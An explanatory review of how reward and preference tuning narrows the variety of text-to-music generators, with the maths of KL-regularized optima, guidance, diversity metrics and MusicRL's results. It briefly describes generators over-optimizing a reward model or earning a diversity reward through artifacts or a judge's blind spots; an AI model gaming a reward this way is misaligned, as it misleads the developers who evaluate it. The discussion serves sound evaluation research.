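# Loss of variety in music generators tuned with reinforcement learning or preference data: what has been measured

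## How are music generators tuned on rewards and preferences, and why might that reduce variety?

A text-to-music model is a neural network that turns a written description, such as "upbeat workout music", into a recording. Developers first train the model on a large collection of recordings so that it learns to imitate them. Many then tune it towards music that listeners or automatic scoring systems rate highly, a stage that Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026) describe as increasingly common in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*. This tuning can raise ratings, but it may also make the outputs more alike, so that somebody who asks for workout music five times gets five nearly identical tracks.

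Very different pieces of music can suit the same prompt. Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024) tuned a music generator on human feedback at scale in *MusicRL*, a Google DeepMind project. They note that a prompt for workout music could mean a retro guitar solo or a technopop beat. They want clips to differ in things like melody and performance, while musicality and fit to the prompt stay high. Tuning is therefore meant to reduce some variety by removing distorted or off-prompt clips, but it becomes a problem when good clips disappear too.

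### From a prompt to a clip

A recording at 32 kHz contains 32,000 numbers per second, so most systems generate a compressed description instead, which a decoder turns into audio. MusicGen, a model from Meta described in *Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (Copet, Kreuk and colleagues, 2023), uses a codec (a network that compresses and reconstructs sound) that divides the audio into 50 frames a second and describes each frame with four tokens. Each token is an entry in a table of 2,048. The first token gives a rough version of the frame, and each later one corrects some of the remaining error. Thirty seconds of music take 6,000 tokens. MusicGen predicts four at a time, staggered by one frame each, so it needs about 1,500 steps.

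MusicLM, the Google model that MusicRL builds on, also generates tokens in sequence. Its "semantic" tokens represent the long-range structure of the piece, and its "acoustic" tokens represent the sound itself.

At each step a token model gives every entry in its table a score, called a logit. The sampler turns the logits into probabilities and draws a token at random:

probability of a token ∝ exp(logit / T)

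The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and T is the temperature. At T = 1 the sampler uses the model's probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature shifts probability toward the most likely tokens. If three tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% at T = 1, they have about 78%, 17% and 5% at T = 1/3. Near T = 0 the sampler almost always picks the most likely token. Copet and colleagues sampled at T = 1 but drew only from the 250 most likely tokens, which also cuts off rare choices. The MusicRL team chose a temperature of 0.99 by listening for a good balance between quality and diversity.

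Every token the sampler draws becomes part of the context for the next prediction. A different choice in the first second can therefore change the rest of the clip, and one prompt yields many different clips.

Diffusion and flow models start from random noise in the shape of the compressed recording and refine the whole clip at once over a series of steps. To train a diffusion model, developers add noise to real clips and teach the network to predict that noise. At generation time, the sampler removes the predicted noise bit by bit. A flow model predicts a velocity, the direction and speed at which the noisy clip should move towards music, and the sampler follows it. *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* (2026), for example, describes a sampler that takes 25 such steps from a fixed random seed. The seed sets the starting noise, which is the main source of variety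 here. Fixing the seed makes a run repeatable, and changing it produces a new clip.

### Tuning on a reward

Pretraining teaches a token model to predict the next token of existing recordings, but it doesn't measure whether listeners would enjoy what the model generates. Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning adds a signal for this. In each round, the model generates clips for a batch of prompts, a reward function scores each clip, and the training algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring clips more likely and those of low-scoring clips less likely.

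The reward can be an automatic measure of sound quality or of fit to the prompt, or it can come from a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between two clips. *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (Herremans and Roy, 2025) describes the usual method, the Bradley-Terry model, in which the predicted chance that a listener prefers clip A to clip B depends only on the difference between the two clips' scores.

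A tuning algorithm needs a baseline for judging whether an output's reward is high. The MusicRL team used REINFORCE and compared each clip's reward with the return predicted by a second network. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead generates several outputs for the same prompt and compares their rewards with each other. Liu, Huang and colleagues found in *DiverseGRPO* that image generators trained with GRPO produce increasingly similar images late in training, which they attribute partly to a reward that scores each image separately. A music reward that scores each clip separately has the same problem, because ten copies of the best clip earn as much as ten different clips of equal quality.

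With nothing to hold it back, the model could drift to whatever the reward function happens to overrate. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, in most cases the base model, meaning the generator as it stood before tuning. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) defines for two distributions P and Q as

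KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

It is zero when P and Q agree and grows as P puts weight on things that Q finds improbable. The full objective is then

average reward − β × KL(tuned ‖ base)

where β sets the price of moving away. Some developers fix β in advance, and others adjust it during training to keep the divergence near a chosen value.

### The distribution that tuning aims at

This objective has an exact best solution, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains a short proof. Take one prompt, and treat the probability of each possible output y as a free quantity, subject to the condition that all of them add up to one. At the maximum, a small change in any of these probabilities gains nothing, which gives

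r(y) − β (log [tuned(y) / base(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Here r(y) is the reward and λ is a constant that enforces the condition on the sum. Solving for the tuned probability gives

tuned(y) ∝ base(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Tuning multiplies the base model's probability for each output by a factor that grows exponentially with the output's reward. The change in the relative probability of two outputs depends on the difference in their rewards divided by β. With β at 0.1, if one clip scores 0.2 higher than another, tuning multiplies its probability relative to the other's by exp(2), or about 7.4.

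Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same solution without running the loop. It starts from a fixed set of pairs, each with a preferred clip and a rejected clip for the same prompt. As Herremans and Roy show, one can turn the formula around and read the reward off the two models' probabilities: it equals β log [tuned(y) / base(y)] plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two clips for one prompt the constant cancels. Developers can then train the generator directly on the loss

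−log σ( β log [tuned(preferred) / base(preferred)] − β log [tuned(rejected) / base(rejected)] )

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the tuned model raises the preferred clip, relative to the base model, by more than the rejected one. Diffusion models do not give the probability of a clip in a usable form. For them, Modrzejewski and colleagues explain, Diffusion-DPO substitutes a difference between denoising errors on the two clips, so the link to the exact formula is looser.

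This example uses invented numbers to show how strong the exponential factor is. The base model answers a certain prompt in four styles, each 25% of the time, and the reward function gives them scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. The last column shows the effective number of styles, calculated as the exponentiated entropy, exp(−Σ p log p). It is 4 when all four styles are equally common and 1 when only one remains.

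| | Style A (reward 0.8) | Style B (0.6) | Style C (0.5) | Style D (0.3) | Effective number of styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 4 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 38.7% | 25.9% | 21.2% | 14.2% | 3.76 |
| Optimum, β = 0.2 | 59.8% | 22.0% | 13.3% | 4.9% | 2.88 |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | 83.9% | 11.4% | 4.2% | 0.6% | 1.74 |
| Optimum, β = 0.05 | 98.0% | 1.8% | 0.2% | under 0.01% | 1.11 |

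At β = 0.1, the model has lost more than half of its effective variety, although styles A and B differ by only 0.2 in reward. The average reward has risen from 0.55 to 0.76. The penalty still keeps the model from producing only style A. Doing so would raise the average reward to 0.80, but the objective after the penalty would be about 0.66, compared with 0.68 for the mixture in the table. A larger β preserves more variety but lowers the average reward. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), which concerns image generators, shows that as β approaches zero, all the probability concentrates on the single output with the highest reward.

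*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that outputs with the same reward keep the proportions they had in the base model, so equal rewards do not restore balance. If the base model chose one style four times as often as another and both earn the same reward, the tuned model will still choose it four times as often.

Researchers disagree about whether to call this collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues from the formula that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because the optimum gives some probability to everything the reference model could produce. GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude instead that the objective itself reduces diversity, whichever algorithm optimizes it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in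 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward collapse to maximizing average reward, and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that developers have to set carefully.

The safeguard is weak for a listener. Style D still appears at β = 0.1, but its share is only 0.6%, so someone who generates twenty clips has about an 11% chance of hearing it. The base model would almost certainly have produced it in the same number of clips.

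Narrowing is not inevitable. According to the conference abstract by GX-Chen and colleagues, the target depends on the reward, the reference model, and the type and strength of the penalty, and some combinations make the mix of outputs more even. For example, suppose a base model produces one style 70% of the time and three others 10% each. If the common style earns a reward of 0.5 and the others earn 0.7, with β at 0.1, the optimum is close to 25% each, and the effective number of styles rises from about 2.6 to 4. A reward that only favours clean recordings over distorted ones, equally in every style, would leave the mix of styles unchanged. The formula therefore gives a reason to suspect a loss of variety, but the size of the loss in any particular system has to be measured.

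A training run need not reach the optimum. MusicRL trained on a reward model of user preferences for 5,000 steps but kept the model from step 2,000 because over-optimization set in early. Stopping there may leave a generator less narrow than the formula predicts. MusicRL also tuned one version in two stages and measured the KL penalty in the second stage against the model from the first. In the ideal case, the exponential factors of the two stages multiply, so the final model can be far from the original generator even if the second stage's penalty is small.

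Training can also produce a model with less variety than the ideal. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses rewards that only mark an output as valid or invalid. The ideal result is the base model with invalid outputs removed and the relative probabilities of the valid ones unchanged. If the network cannot represent that distribution, training with a small β favours models that produce valid outputs more often, even if they produce few different ones. This is a qualitative prediction, and it implies that a KL term in the training recipe is not evidence that variety survived.

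### Guidance and temperature narrow the output too

Many generators use classifier-free guidance (CFG) when they sample. In training, developers remove the prompt from some of the examples, 20% of them in MusicGen's case, so that one network learns to predict both with a prompt and without. At each sampling step the network then runs twice, and the sampler combines the results. Cideron, Agostinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Rewarded CFG Distillation*, write the rule for a token model as

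guided logit = γ × (logit with the prompt) + (1 − γ) × (logit without the prompt)

When the guidance factor γ is 1, the rule returns the model's ordinary prediction for the prompt. Values above 1 move the result beyond that prediction, further from what the model would predict with an empty prompt. Developers can replace the empty prompt with a negative one, such as "Bad audio quality." Both MusicGen and the 2025 distillation work use a guidance factor of 3.

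Rewriting the rule in probabilities, at temperature 1, makes the cause of the narrowing visible:

guided(token) ∝ prompted(token) × [prompted(token) / unprompted(token)]^(γ − 1)

This formula has the same form as the optimum of KL-regularized tuning. The "reward" is the logarithm of the ratio in brackets, which is high for tokens that the prompt makes more likely than usual, and 1 / (γ − 1) takes the place of β. A factor of 3 corresponds to a β of 0.5. Suppose the three tokens from the earlier example, which have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% with the prompt, are equally likely without it. Guidance at 3 changes the probabilities to 78%, 17% and 5%, the same result as a temperature of 1/3. The correspondence holds for each token and only loosely for a whole clip, but in both cases guidance favors what is typical of the prompt, so unusual responses to it become rarer.

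Diffusion and flow models apply the rule to the predicted noise or velocity. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) explains that, for images, guidance roughly amounts to sampling from a sharpened distribution, which favors the dominant kinds of picture for a prompt and suppresses the rarer ones. *MuseControlLite* (2025) also describes guidance for music as a trade-off between quality and diversity. Some designers vary the guidance strength within a clip. The audio model in *Generative Audio Language Modeling with Continuous-valued Tokens and Masked Next-Token Prediction* (2025) starts with strong guidance and lowers it during decoding, so that early tokens follow the prompt closely and later ones have more freedom.

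Guidance scales can be compared directly only when they follow the same convention. Some formulas weight the two predictions by 1 + β and −β, where β is the guidance scale and is unrelated to the KL penalty. A β of 2 in those formulas is equivalent to a γ of 3 above.

Lower temperature, stronger guidance and reward tuning can thus all make a set of clips less varied. If researchers sample the base model without guidance and the tuned model with it, and the tuned clips sound more alike, they cannot tell how much of the difference came from the training. To isolate the effect of tuning, a comparison has to hold temperature, guidance and any cut-off on rare tokens fixed. The MusicRL team sampled all its models at the same temperature, which rules out temperature differences as an explanation. If the tuning teaches a model to imitate guided outputs, the tuned model carries the guidance in its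 weights, so researchers need to measure the base model both with and without guidance.

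## How can the variety of generated music be measured?

Testing how tuning affects variety requires clips from the base model, clips from the tuned model, and a numerical measure of how varied each set is. Many such measures exist, and they can give conflicting results for the same two models. If the prompts are poorly chosen, most of the measures can fail to detect a collapse in variety.

### One clip for each prompt, or several clips for one

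Within-prompt diversity is how much outputs for the same prompt differ from each other, and across-prompt diversity is how much outputs for different prompts differ. Someone who asks for workout music five times will notice a loss of within-prompt diversity, but a company that fills a catalogue from thousands of different prompts may never notice it.

A test that generates one clip per prompt can give the highest possible variety score to a model that returns the same clip every time a prompt is repeated. The Vendi score, explained below, is the effective number of distinct clips in a set. Suppose a model has one fixed clip for each of ten prompts, and the ten clips are completely dissimilar. Sampling the model once on each prompt gives a score of 10, the highest possible for ten clips, while sampling it ten times on one prompt gives a score of 1, the lowest possible.

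In *Conditional Vendi Score*, Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues (2024) also argue, in general terms, that the ordinary score cannot distinguish the prompts' contribution to variety from the model's. They propose a version that removes the prompts' contribution, and test it on images, image captions and text. A simpler remedy is to compute the score separately for each prompt and average the results.

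Averaging the distance over all pairs of clips can hide a loss of variety within prompts, even when the researcher generates several clips per prompt. With 100 prompts and 10 clips each, there are 499,500 pairs of clips, and only 4,500 (0.9%) come from the same prompt. If tuning reduced the average distance within prompts from 0.3 to zero and left the other distances unchanged, the average over all pairs would fall by less than 0.003.

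Keating, Schaffer and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of sampling in *MADlibs*. They generated 10,000 clips per model with each of five methods of writing prompts. One method repeated an empty prompt 10,000 times, which measures within-prompt diversity for that prompt. Another combined four moods, four styles and four instruments into 64 distinct prompts, while the most varied method produced 10,000 different ones. Musical features of the outputs, such as key and instruments, changed little from one method to another, and differences between models were usually larger. The empty prompt was the main exception, most clearly for MusicGen.

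### The average distance between clips

Most measures for audio start with an embedding model, a network that turns a clip into a vector (a list of numbers) so that similar clips lie close together. A common choice is CLAP, which places audio and text in one space and can therefore also score how well a clip fits its prompt. The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

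It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, or orthogonal. The cosine distance is one minus this similarity. For k clips with embeddings e₁ to eₖ, the mean pairwise cosine distance is

D = [2 / (k(k − 1))] × Σ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)), summed over all pairs with i < j

Five clips give 10 pairs, and ten give 45. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), a study of text generators, measures within-prompt diversity by computing D for each prompt and weighting every prompt equally.

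Distances can only be compared when they come from the same embedding model. With CLAP, Keating and colleagues found a mean distance of 0.61 for a set of human-made recordings. Averaged over their five prompting methods, the distance was 0.52 for DiffRhythm, 0.42 for MusicGen and 0.33 for ACE-Step, the newest of the three generators. ACE-Step also had the highest CLAP score for fit to the prompt. The three models differ in training data, design and tuning, any of which may explain the differences in distance. The figures therefore show how much less varied generated music can be than human-made music, but they do not measure the effect of tuning.

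If a model produces many styles of music, tuning could remove half of them and hardly change the average distance between clips. Suppose a model has m equally common styles, clips within a style are identical, and clips from different styles are completely dissimilar. The average distance in a large sample is then 1 − 1/m. It falls from 0.75 to 0.50 when the number of styles drops from four to two, but only from 0.97 to 0.94 when the number drops from 32 to 16.

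The average pairwise distance can also be the same for quite different sets. If four clips consist of two tracks, each produced twice, two of the six pairs have distance 0 and four have distance 1, so the average is 2/3. Four different clips have the same average if every pair has distance 2/3, although a listener would hear four tracks instead of two.

### The Vendi score

The Vendi score separates these cases. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed the idea from ecology, where researchers describe a habitat by its effective number of species. Their calculation for n clips has four steps:

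1. Compute the similarity of every pair of clips and put the results in an n × n matrix K. The diagonal entries are all 1, because each clip is identical to itself.
2. Divide every entry of K by n.
3. Find the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ of the divided matrix.
4. Compute exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ), counting 0 log 0 as zero.

An eigenvalue of a matrix is the factor by which the matrix stretches certain vectors. When K holds cosine similarities, each eigenvalue of K/n is the share of the set that lies along one independent direction of the embedding space. The shares add up to 1 because the diagonal entries of K/n do, so step 4 can treat them like probabilities.

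Suppose two of three clips are identical and the third is orthogonal to them. The rows of K are then (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Dividing K by 3 gives a matrix that multiplies (1, 1, 0) by 2/3, (0, 0, 1) by 1/3 and (1, −1, 0) by 0, so its eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The entropy is (2/3) log 1.5 + (1/3) log 3, or about 0.637, and its exponential is about 1.89.

| Three clips | Eigenvalues of K/3 | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score |
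|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two identical, one orthogonal | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 0.67 | 1.89 |
| All orthogonal | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 3 |

The two sets of four clips have the same average distance, but the Vendi score is 2 for the set with repeated tracks and about 3.46 for the set of four different tracks.

*DRAGON* (Bai, Casebeer and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for tuning music generators on rewards that include the Vendi score, but its formula for the score omits the division by n and uses the eigenvalues of K itself. As printed, the formula gives 1 for three orthogonal clips and 0.04 for three identical ones. The paper also describes a score of v as the diversity of v completely dissimilar vectors, which is true only with the division, so the error may be confined to the printed formula.

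If clips are identical within each group and completely dissimilar between groups, the eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the sample. The Vendi score then equals the measure used earlier, the effective number of styles, so the four-style example with β = 0.1 scores about 1.74 in a large sample.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the formula to a family of scores, each with an order that sets how much rare items count. Low orders count rare items almost fully, and the infinite order depends only on the most common kind. For the same example, the score is about 3.5 at order 0.1 and 1.19 at infinite order. Tuning often makes styles rare without removing them, so two researchers using different orders could report a small loss and a severe one from the same clips. The paper recommends a low order for measuring diversity and the infinite order for detecting duplicates.

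Pairs of real clips seldom have a similarity of zero. If every pair among ten clips had a similarity of 0.39, the average that Keating and colleagues found for human-made music, the Vendi score would be about 6.65 instead of 10. At ACE-Step's average of 0.67, it would be about 3.5.

The score also depends on the number of clips. It cannot exceed that number or, with cosine similarities, the number of dimensions in the embedding (512 for the version of CLAP used in DRAGON). Small samples also underestimate variety. For example, four clips from a model with four equally common styles will include all four styles only about 9% of the time. The base and tuned models therefore need the same number of clips per prompt, and scores from studies with different numbers are not comparable.

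### Distance to human-made music

Many papers on music generators report neither of these scores and give the Fréchet audio distance (FAD) instead. FAD compares generated clips with a reference set, usually of human-made recordings. The researcher embeds both sets and computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of each. The covariance describes how widely the vectors spread and in which directions. Then

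FAD = |μ_gen − μ_ref|² + tr(Σ_gen + Σ_ref − 2(Σ_gen Σ_ref)^½)

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Lower is better, and FAD is zero when the two sets have the same mean and the same covariance.

A loss of variety can raise FAD, because the covariance shrinks. But so can poor sound, and an improvement in one can hide a decline in the other. With a single dimension the formula becomes

FAD = (μ_gen − μ_ref)² + (σ_gen − σ_ref)²

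where σ is the standard deviation. Let the reference have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the base model have the right spread but a mean of 0.6 because all its clips sound slightly muffled. Its FAD is 0.36. Tuning removes the muffling and moves the mean to 0, but also halves the standard deviation. FAD falls to 0.25, so the tuned model looks better after losing half of its spread.

FAD can miss a collapse completely, because it uses only means and covariances. In the same one-dimensional example, a model that produces only two stock clips, at −1 and +1, equally often has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so its FAD is zero. A collapsed model can also score zero in more dimensions, but it needs more stock clips to match the covariance exactly. FAD also pools clips from all prompts, so a model with one fixed clip per prompt can score perfectly.

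FAD also depends on the number of clips. Modrzejewski and colleagues explain that small samples usually raise it. *Adapting Frechet Audio Distance for Generative Music Evaluation* (2023) shows that the score falls at different rates for different models as the sample grows, so using the same number of clips for each model does not fully remove the bias. Part of this bias gives models with less varied output an advantage, because the mean estimated from N clips differs from the true mean by an average squared distance of tr(Σ_gen)/N, which is smaller when the clips are more alike. To correct for the bias, the paper computes FAD at several sample sizes and extrapolates to an infinite one.

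Modrzejewski and colleagues describe an alternative, the kernel audio distance, which avoids this bias and does not assume that the embeddings follow a bell-shaped distribution. *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* (2025) proposes another, the MAUVE Audio Divergence. In tests on artificially altered music, its average rank correlation was 0.84, compared with 0.49 for FAD computed with the widely used VGGish encoder. Both alternatives still combine quality and variety in one number.

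Precision and recall measure quality and variety separately. Precision is the share of generated clips that fall in the region of the reference set, and recall is the share of reference clips that fall in the region of the generated set. A common way to estimate recall is to draw a ball around each generated clip, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest generated neighbor, and count the reference clips that lie in at least one ball. If 60% of the reference music is rock and 40% is jazz, a tuned model that makes only convincing rock has a precision of 100% and a recall of about 60%.

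A generated clip far from all the others gets a very large ball, which can inflate recall. Coverage avoids this by drawing the balls around the reference clips and counting how many contain at least one generated clip. Both measures are better at detecting that a style has disappeared than that it has become rare. If the tuned model makes jazz 2% of the time, a test with 2,000 clips contains about 40 jazz clips, which may be enough to cover much of the jazz region. Like FAD, both measures usually pool all prompts.

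### Notes, chords and other musical features

Some generators write notes or chords instead of sound, so researchers can count patterns in their output directly. One possible measure is n-gram diversity, which Friedman and Dieng describe for text. It is the number of distinct sequences of n items divided by the total number of such sequences. For chords with n = 2, it is the number of distinct pairs of neighboring chords divided by the total number of pairs.

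Self-BLEU compares whole outputs with one another. It uses BLEU, a machine translation metric that measures how many of a text's short sequences also occur in reference texts. Each output is scored with the others as references, and the scores are averaged. Identical pieces get a Self-BLEU of 1, and lower values mean more variety.

Both measures depend on how the researcher encodes the music. The progressions C–G–Am–F and D–A–Bm–G are the same progression in two keys, but they share no pair of neighboring chords. The output of a model that learned a single progression and transposed it at random would therefore look varied. The researcher can prevent this by transposing all pieces to one key first, or by encoding each chord by its place in the key.

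Entropy is another common measure:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of notes with a given pitch, or of chords of a given type. A piece that divides its time equally among four chords has a chord entropy of 2 bits. This measures variety within the piece, so a model that writes the same piece a hundred times also averages 2 bits. If four pieces each repeat a single, different chord, each piece has an entropy of 0, but pooling them gives 2 bits. Both values are needed to measure how much the pieces differ in their choice of chords, which is the pooled entropy minus the average. This difference is 0 bits for the hundred copies and 2 bits for the four different pieces.

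The same caution applies to simple statistics. Zhang, Yu and Takasu (2023), in *Controllable Lyrics-to-Melody Generation*, steer a generator with nine statistics of each melody: the range, average and variance of its pitches, note lengths and rests. High pitch variance means that the pitches within one melody are widely spread. To measure how much a set of melodies differ, a researcher has to look at how these statistics vary from one melody to the next. *Frechet Music Distance* (2024) compares music with a reference set by applying the Fréchet formula to embeddings of symbolic music, so it also combines quality and variety.

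Measuring musical features can show which kind of variety is missing from generated audio, which an average distance cannot. Keating and colleagues used separate detectors for key, beat and instruments. All three generators they tested produced pieces with very few instruments at least 2.5 times as often as such pieces appeared in the human-made reference set. The generators also overused common keys such as C and G major, and ACE-Step almost never produced some keys, whatever the prompts. Comparing the same features before and after tuning could show which part of the music had narrowed, although the results would include the detectors' errors.

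### What an embedding model can miss

An embedding distance reflects only the differences that the embedding model preserves. If two clips with different melodies get nearly the same vector, every measure computed from those vectors will count them as near-copies.

Jeong (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Task-Induced Encoder Bias in Fréchet Audio Distance*, altered recordings in controlled ways and measured how much FAD changed with each of six embedding models. Jeong scored the changes on a logarithmic scale relative to each model's largest change. Reversing clips or shuffling pieces of them gave an average score of 0.04 for EnCodec (a network trained to compress audio), 0.24 for CLAP and 0.50 for Whisper (a speech recognizer). EnCodec's vectors, averaged over time, therefore contain almost no information about the order of events. Jeong used speech and environmental sounds, so the exact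 values may not hold for music, but the mechanism should, because averaging over time discards most information about the order of any sound.

CLAP embeddings are especially likely to lose musical form. CLAP takes 10 seconds of audio at a time, and Bai and colleagues had to process their 32-second clips to fit it. Averaging the embeddings of several windows would give a piece that starts quiet and ends loud much the same vector as one that starts loud and ends quiet. CLAP also learns from text descriptions, which usually mention genre, instruments and mood but seldom cover how a melody moves. It may therefore preserve melody and rhythm less well than instrumentation, although this would need to be tested on music.

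Researchers sometimes leave a property out of a diversity measure on purpose. In *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces*, Jónsson, Erdem and colleagues (2025) searched for varied synthesizer sounds using standard features of the sound spectrum. They dropped the feature that mainly represents overall energy, so loudness counted for little in their measure of diversity. This suits a study of tone color, but a study of dynamics would need to keep that feature.

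Embedding models can also respond to differences that listeners would not count as musical variety. In Jeong's tests, raising the pitch by one semitone moved FAD by 0.36 of the scale with VGGish and by 0.04 with Whisper, though most people would call the result the same song. White noise also raised FAD, strongly with most encoders and least with Whisper.

Noise can raise or lower a diversity score. Suppose two clips contain the same music and have identical embeddings of length 1. If each clip has its own distortion, which adds a component of length 0.5 in an unrelated direction, their cosine similarity falls from 1 to 1/(1 + 0.5²), or 0.8. Their distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, rises from 0 to 0.2 even though the music is the same. If two completely different clips instead share the same hiss, which adds the same component to both embeddings, their distance falls from 1 to 0.8.

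Tuning usually changes how a model's output sounds, which can affect diversity measured by embedding distance. If the base model produces clips distorted in various ways and tuning removes the distortion, measured diversity can fall even though the music is just as varied. A model trained to increase embedding distance could also earn the reward by producing artifacts, without making the music more varied. Only listening tests can show whether listeners hear the differences that embedding distances measure.

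### A fair before-and-after comparison

A fair test uses the same sampling settings, prompts, clip length and number of clips for the base and tuned models. For diffusion models, using the same starting noise also removes one source of chance differences. Bai and colleagues did this by deriving a random seed from each test prompt, so every model started that prompt from identical noise. But they generated only one clip for each of 2,185 prompts, so their evaluation measures diversity across prompts. Measuring diversity within a prompt requires several seeds per prompt, with the same seeds for both models.

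Researchers can also use sampling temperature to check a diversity measure. *PLDiv* (2026) uses the temperature of text generators as a stand-in for diversity and tests whether diversity scores follow it. A music researcher could lower the base model's temperature and see how far the chosen score falls. If the score barely changes, a small change after tuning does not show that variety was preserved. If it falls substantially, the researcher can compare the loss from tuning to the effect of a temperature change, such as lowering it from 1 to 0.7.

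Diversity should be measured with a different embedding model from the one that supplied the reward. Modrzejewski and colleagues warn that a judge used in training cannot provide independent evidence of improvement. A generator rewarded for diversity computed with CLAP may learn to exploit whatever CLAP exaggerates, and the result would still register as a gain in diversity when evaluated with CLAP.

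A reward for fit to the prompt can distort the result in the other direction, because it pulls every clip's vector towards the vector of the prompt's text. If each clip has a similarity of s to the text and the clips are otherwise unrelated, any two clips have a similarity of s². Raising s from 0.25 to 0.5 then reduces the mean distance in CLAP's space from 0.94 to 0.75. A second embedding model, ideally trained on different data and for a different task, can show whether the clips also became more alike by another standard.

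Researchers should estimate uncertainty from the variation between prompts. The 45 distances among ten clips are not independent, since each clip appears in nine of them, and a model may lose much of its variety on one prompt and none on another. The researcher can compute the change in D for each prompt, average the changes, and divide their standard deviation by the square root of the number of prompts to get the standard error. If D falls by 0.05 on average with a standard deviation of 0.15, then 100 prompts give a 95% interval from about −0.08 to −0.02. With 20 prompts, the interval runs from about −0.12 to +0.02, so the researcher cannot conclude that variety fell.

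*VidTune* (2026), which describes a tool for making video soundtracks, applies such a test to music. It compares two ways of prompting the same generator on 20 prompts, with four clips per prompt from each method, and computes CLAP distances for each prompt. Rewriting the prompts with a language model did not significantly increase diversity overall. For short prompts, the increase in distance had a p-value of 0.079, while a measure of how clearly the clips separate into two groups was significant at the 5% level. With so few prompts, the distance result for short prompts is consistent with either a useful gain or no gain.

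Diversity should also be measured alongside quality, because either result alone can mislead. Random noise could score high on variety, and Friedman and Dieng advise using the Vendi score together with a quality measure. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that diversity fell in text generators while quality clearly rose. On two summarization tasks, the share of comparisons won rose from 26–48% for the base model to 83–95% after post-training.

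The best evidence of musical quality is a blind listening test on the same clips used to measure diversity. Automatic scorers can mislead because some of them give higher scores to particular styles. Modrzejewski and colleagues cite work showing that scorers trained on one popular set of song ratings use genre as a shortcut and overrate pop. A model that drifted towards pop would appear to have improved if it were judged by one of these scorers.

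Researchers can also compare only the good clips. They can ask listeners to rate clips from both models without knowing which model made them, keep those above a fixed rating, and compute within-prompt diversity on equal numbers of the remaining clips from each model. If the base model's remaining clips are no more varied than the tuned model's, tuning mostly removed bad music. Otherwise, it also removed music that people would have liked.

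## What did MusicRL measure, and what loss of variety could it have missed?

MusicRL was the first large study of tuning a music generator on listeners' feedback. Most earlier projects that applied RL to music took their rewards from music theory, such as points for staying in key, and many generated notes instead of recordings. Cideron and colleagues tuned MusicLM, which generates recordings in many genres, and showed that listeners clearly prefer the tuned versions, but they did not measure whether those versions are less varied.

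Other developers have since tuned music generators on preferences, often with simpler methods. Herremans and Roy list DiffRhythm+, JAM and NotaGen, which all use forms of DPO, and Text2midi-InferAlign, which searches for high-scoring music at generation time without changing the model. A later study of guidance distillation started from one of the MusicRL models. MusicRL's preference data are private, as Herremans and Roy point out, so outsiders cannot repeat the training.

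### Three rewards and three tuned models

One reward measures how well the output matches the prompt, using the cosine similarity between their embeddings from MuLan, an embedding model for music and text. MuLan was trained on 10-second clips, so the team split each 30-second output into three parts and averaged the scores.

Another reward is predicted audio quality. Raters scored 20-second clips from 1 to 5 for sound quality, whether or not they liked the music. Some clips were human-made and others came from MusicLM. A network then learned to predict the scores.

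The last reward comes from users. Google put MusicLM online in an app called AI Test Kitchen, which produced two clips for each prompt and let the user give a trophy to the better one. The app didn't tell users what to listen for. The team kept only choices from users who had played both clips, which left 300,000 pairs, and trained a reward model on 285,000 of them. On the other 15,000, the model picked the preferred clip 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A much better score may not be possible, because team members who judged 156 of the pairs themselves also agreed with the users 60% of the time. By comparison, people judging text summaries agree about 73–77% of the time.

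The team trained with REINFORCE and a KL penalty, weighting the reward by 1 − α and the penalty by α. In the notation used earlier, β is α / (1 − α). The paper gives no value for α, so readers cannot use the formula for the optimum to estimate how much variety MusicRL should have lost. Because the tuning data consist of prompts without recordings, the KL penalty is the only part of the objective that keeps the model close to the range of music MusicLM had learned.

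| Model | Tuned from | Reward | Steps | Predicted quality (1–5) | MuLan score | Win rate over MusicLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MusicLM | – | – | – | 3.5 | 0.58 | – |
| MusicRL-R | MusicLM | Prompt fit and quality | 10,000 | 4.4 | 0.71 | 83% |
| MusicRL-U | MusicLM | User preference | 2,000 | 4.0 | 0.55 | 74% |
| MusicRL-RU | MusicRL-R | User preference | 1,000 | Slightly above R | Slightly below R | 87% |

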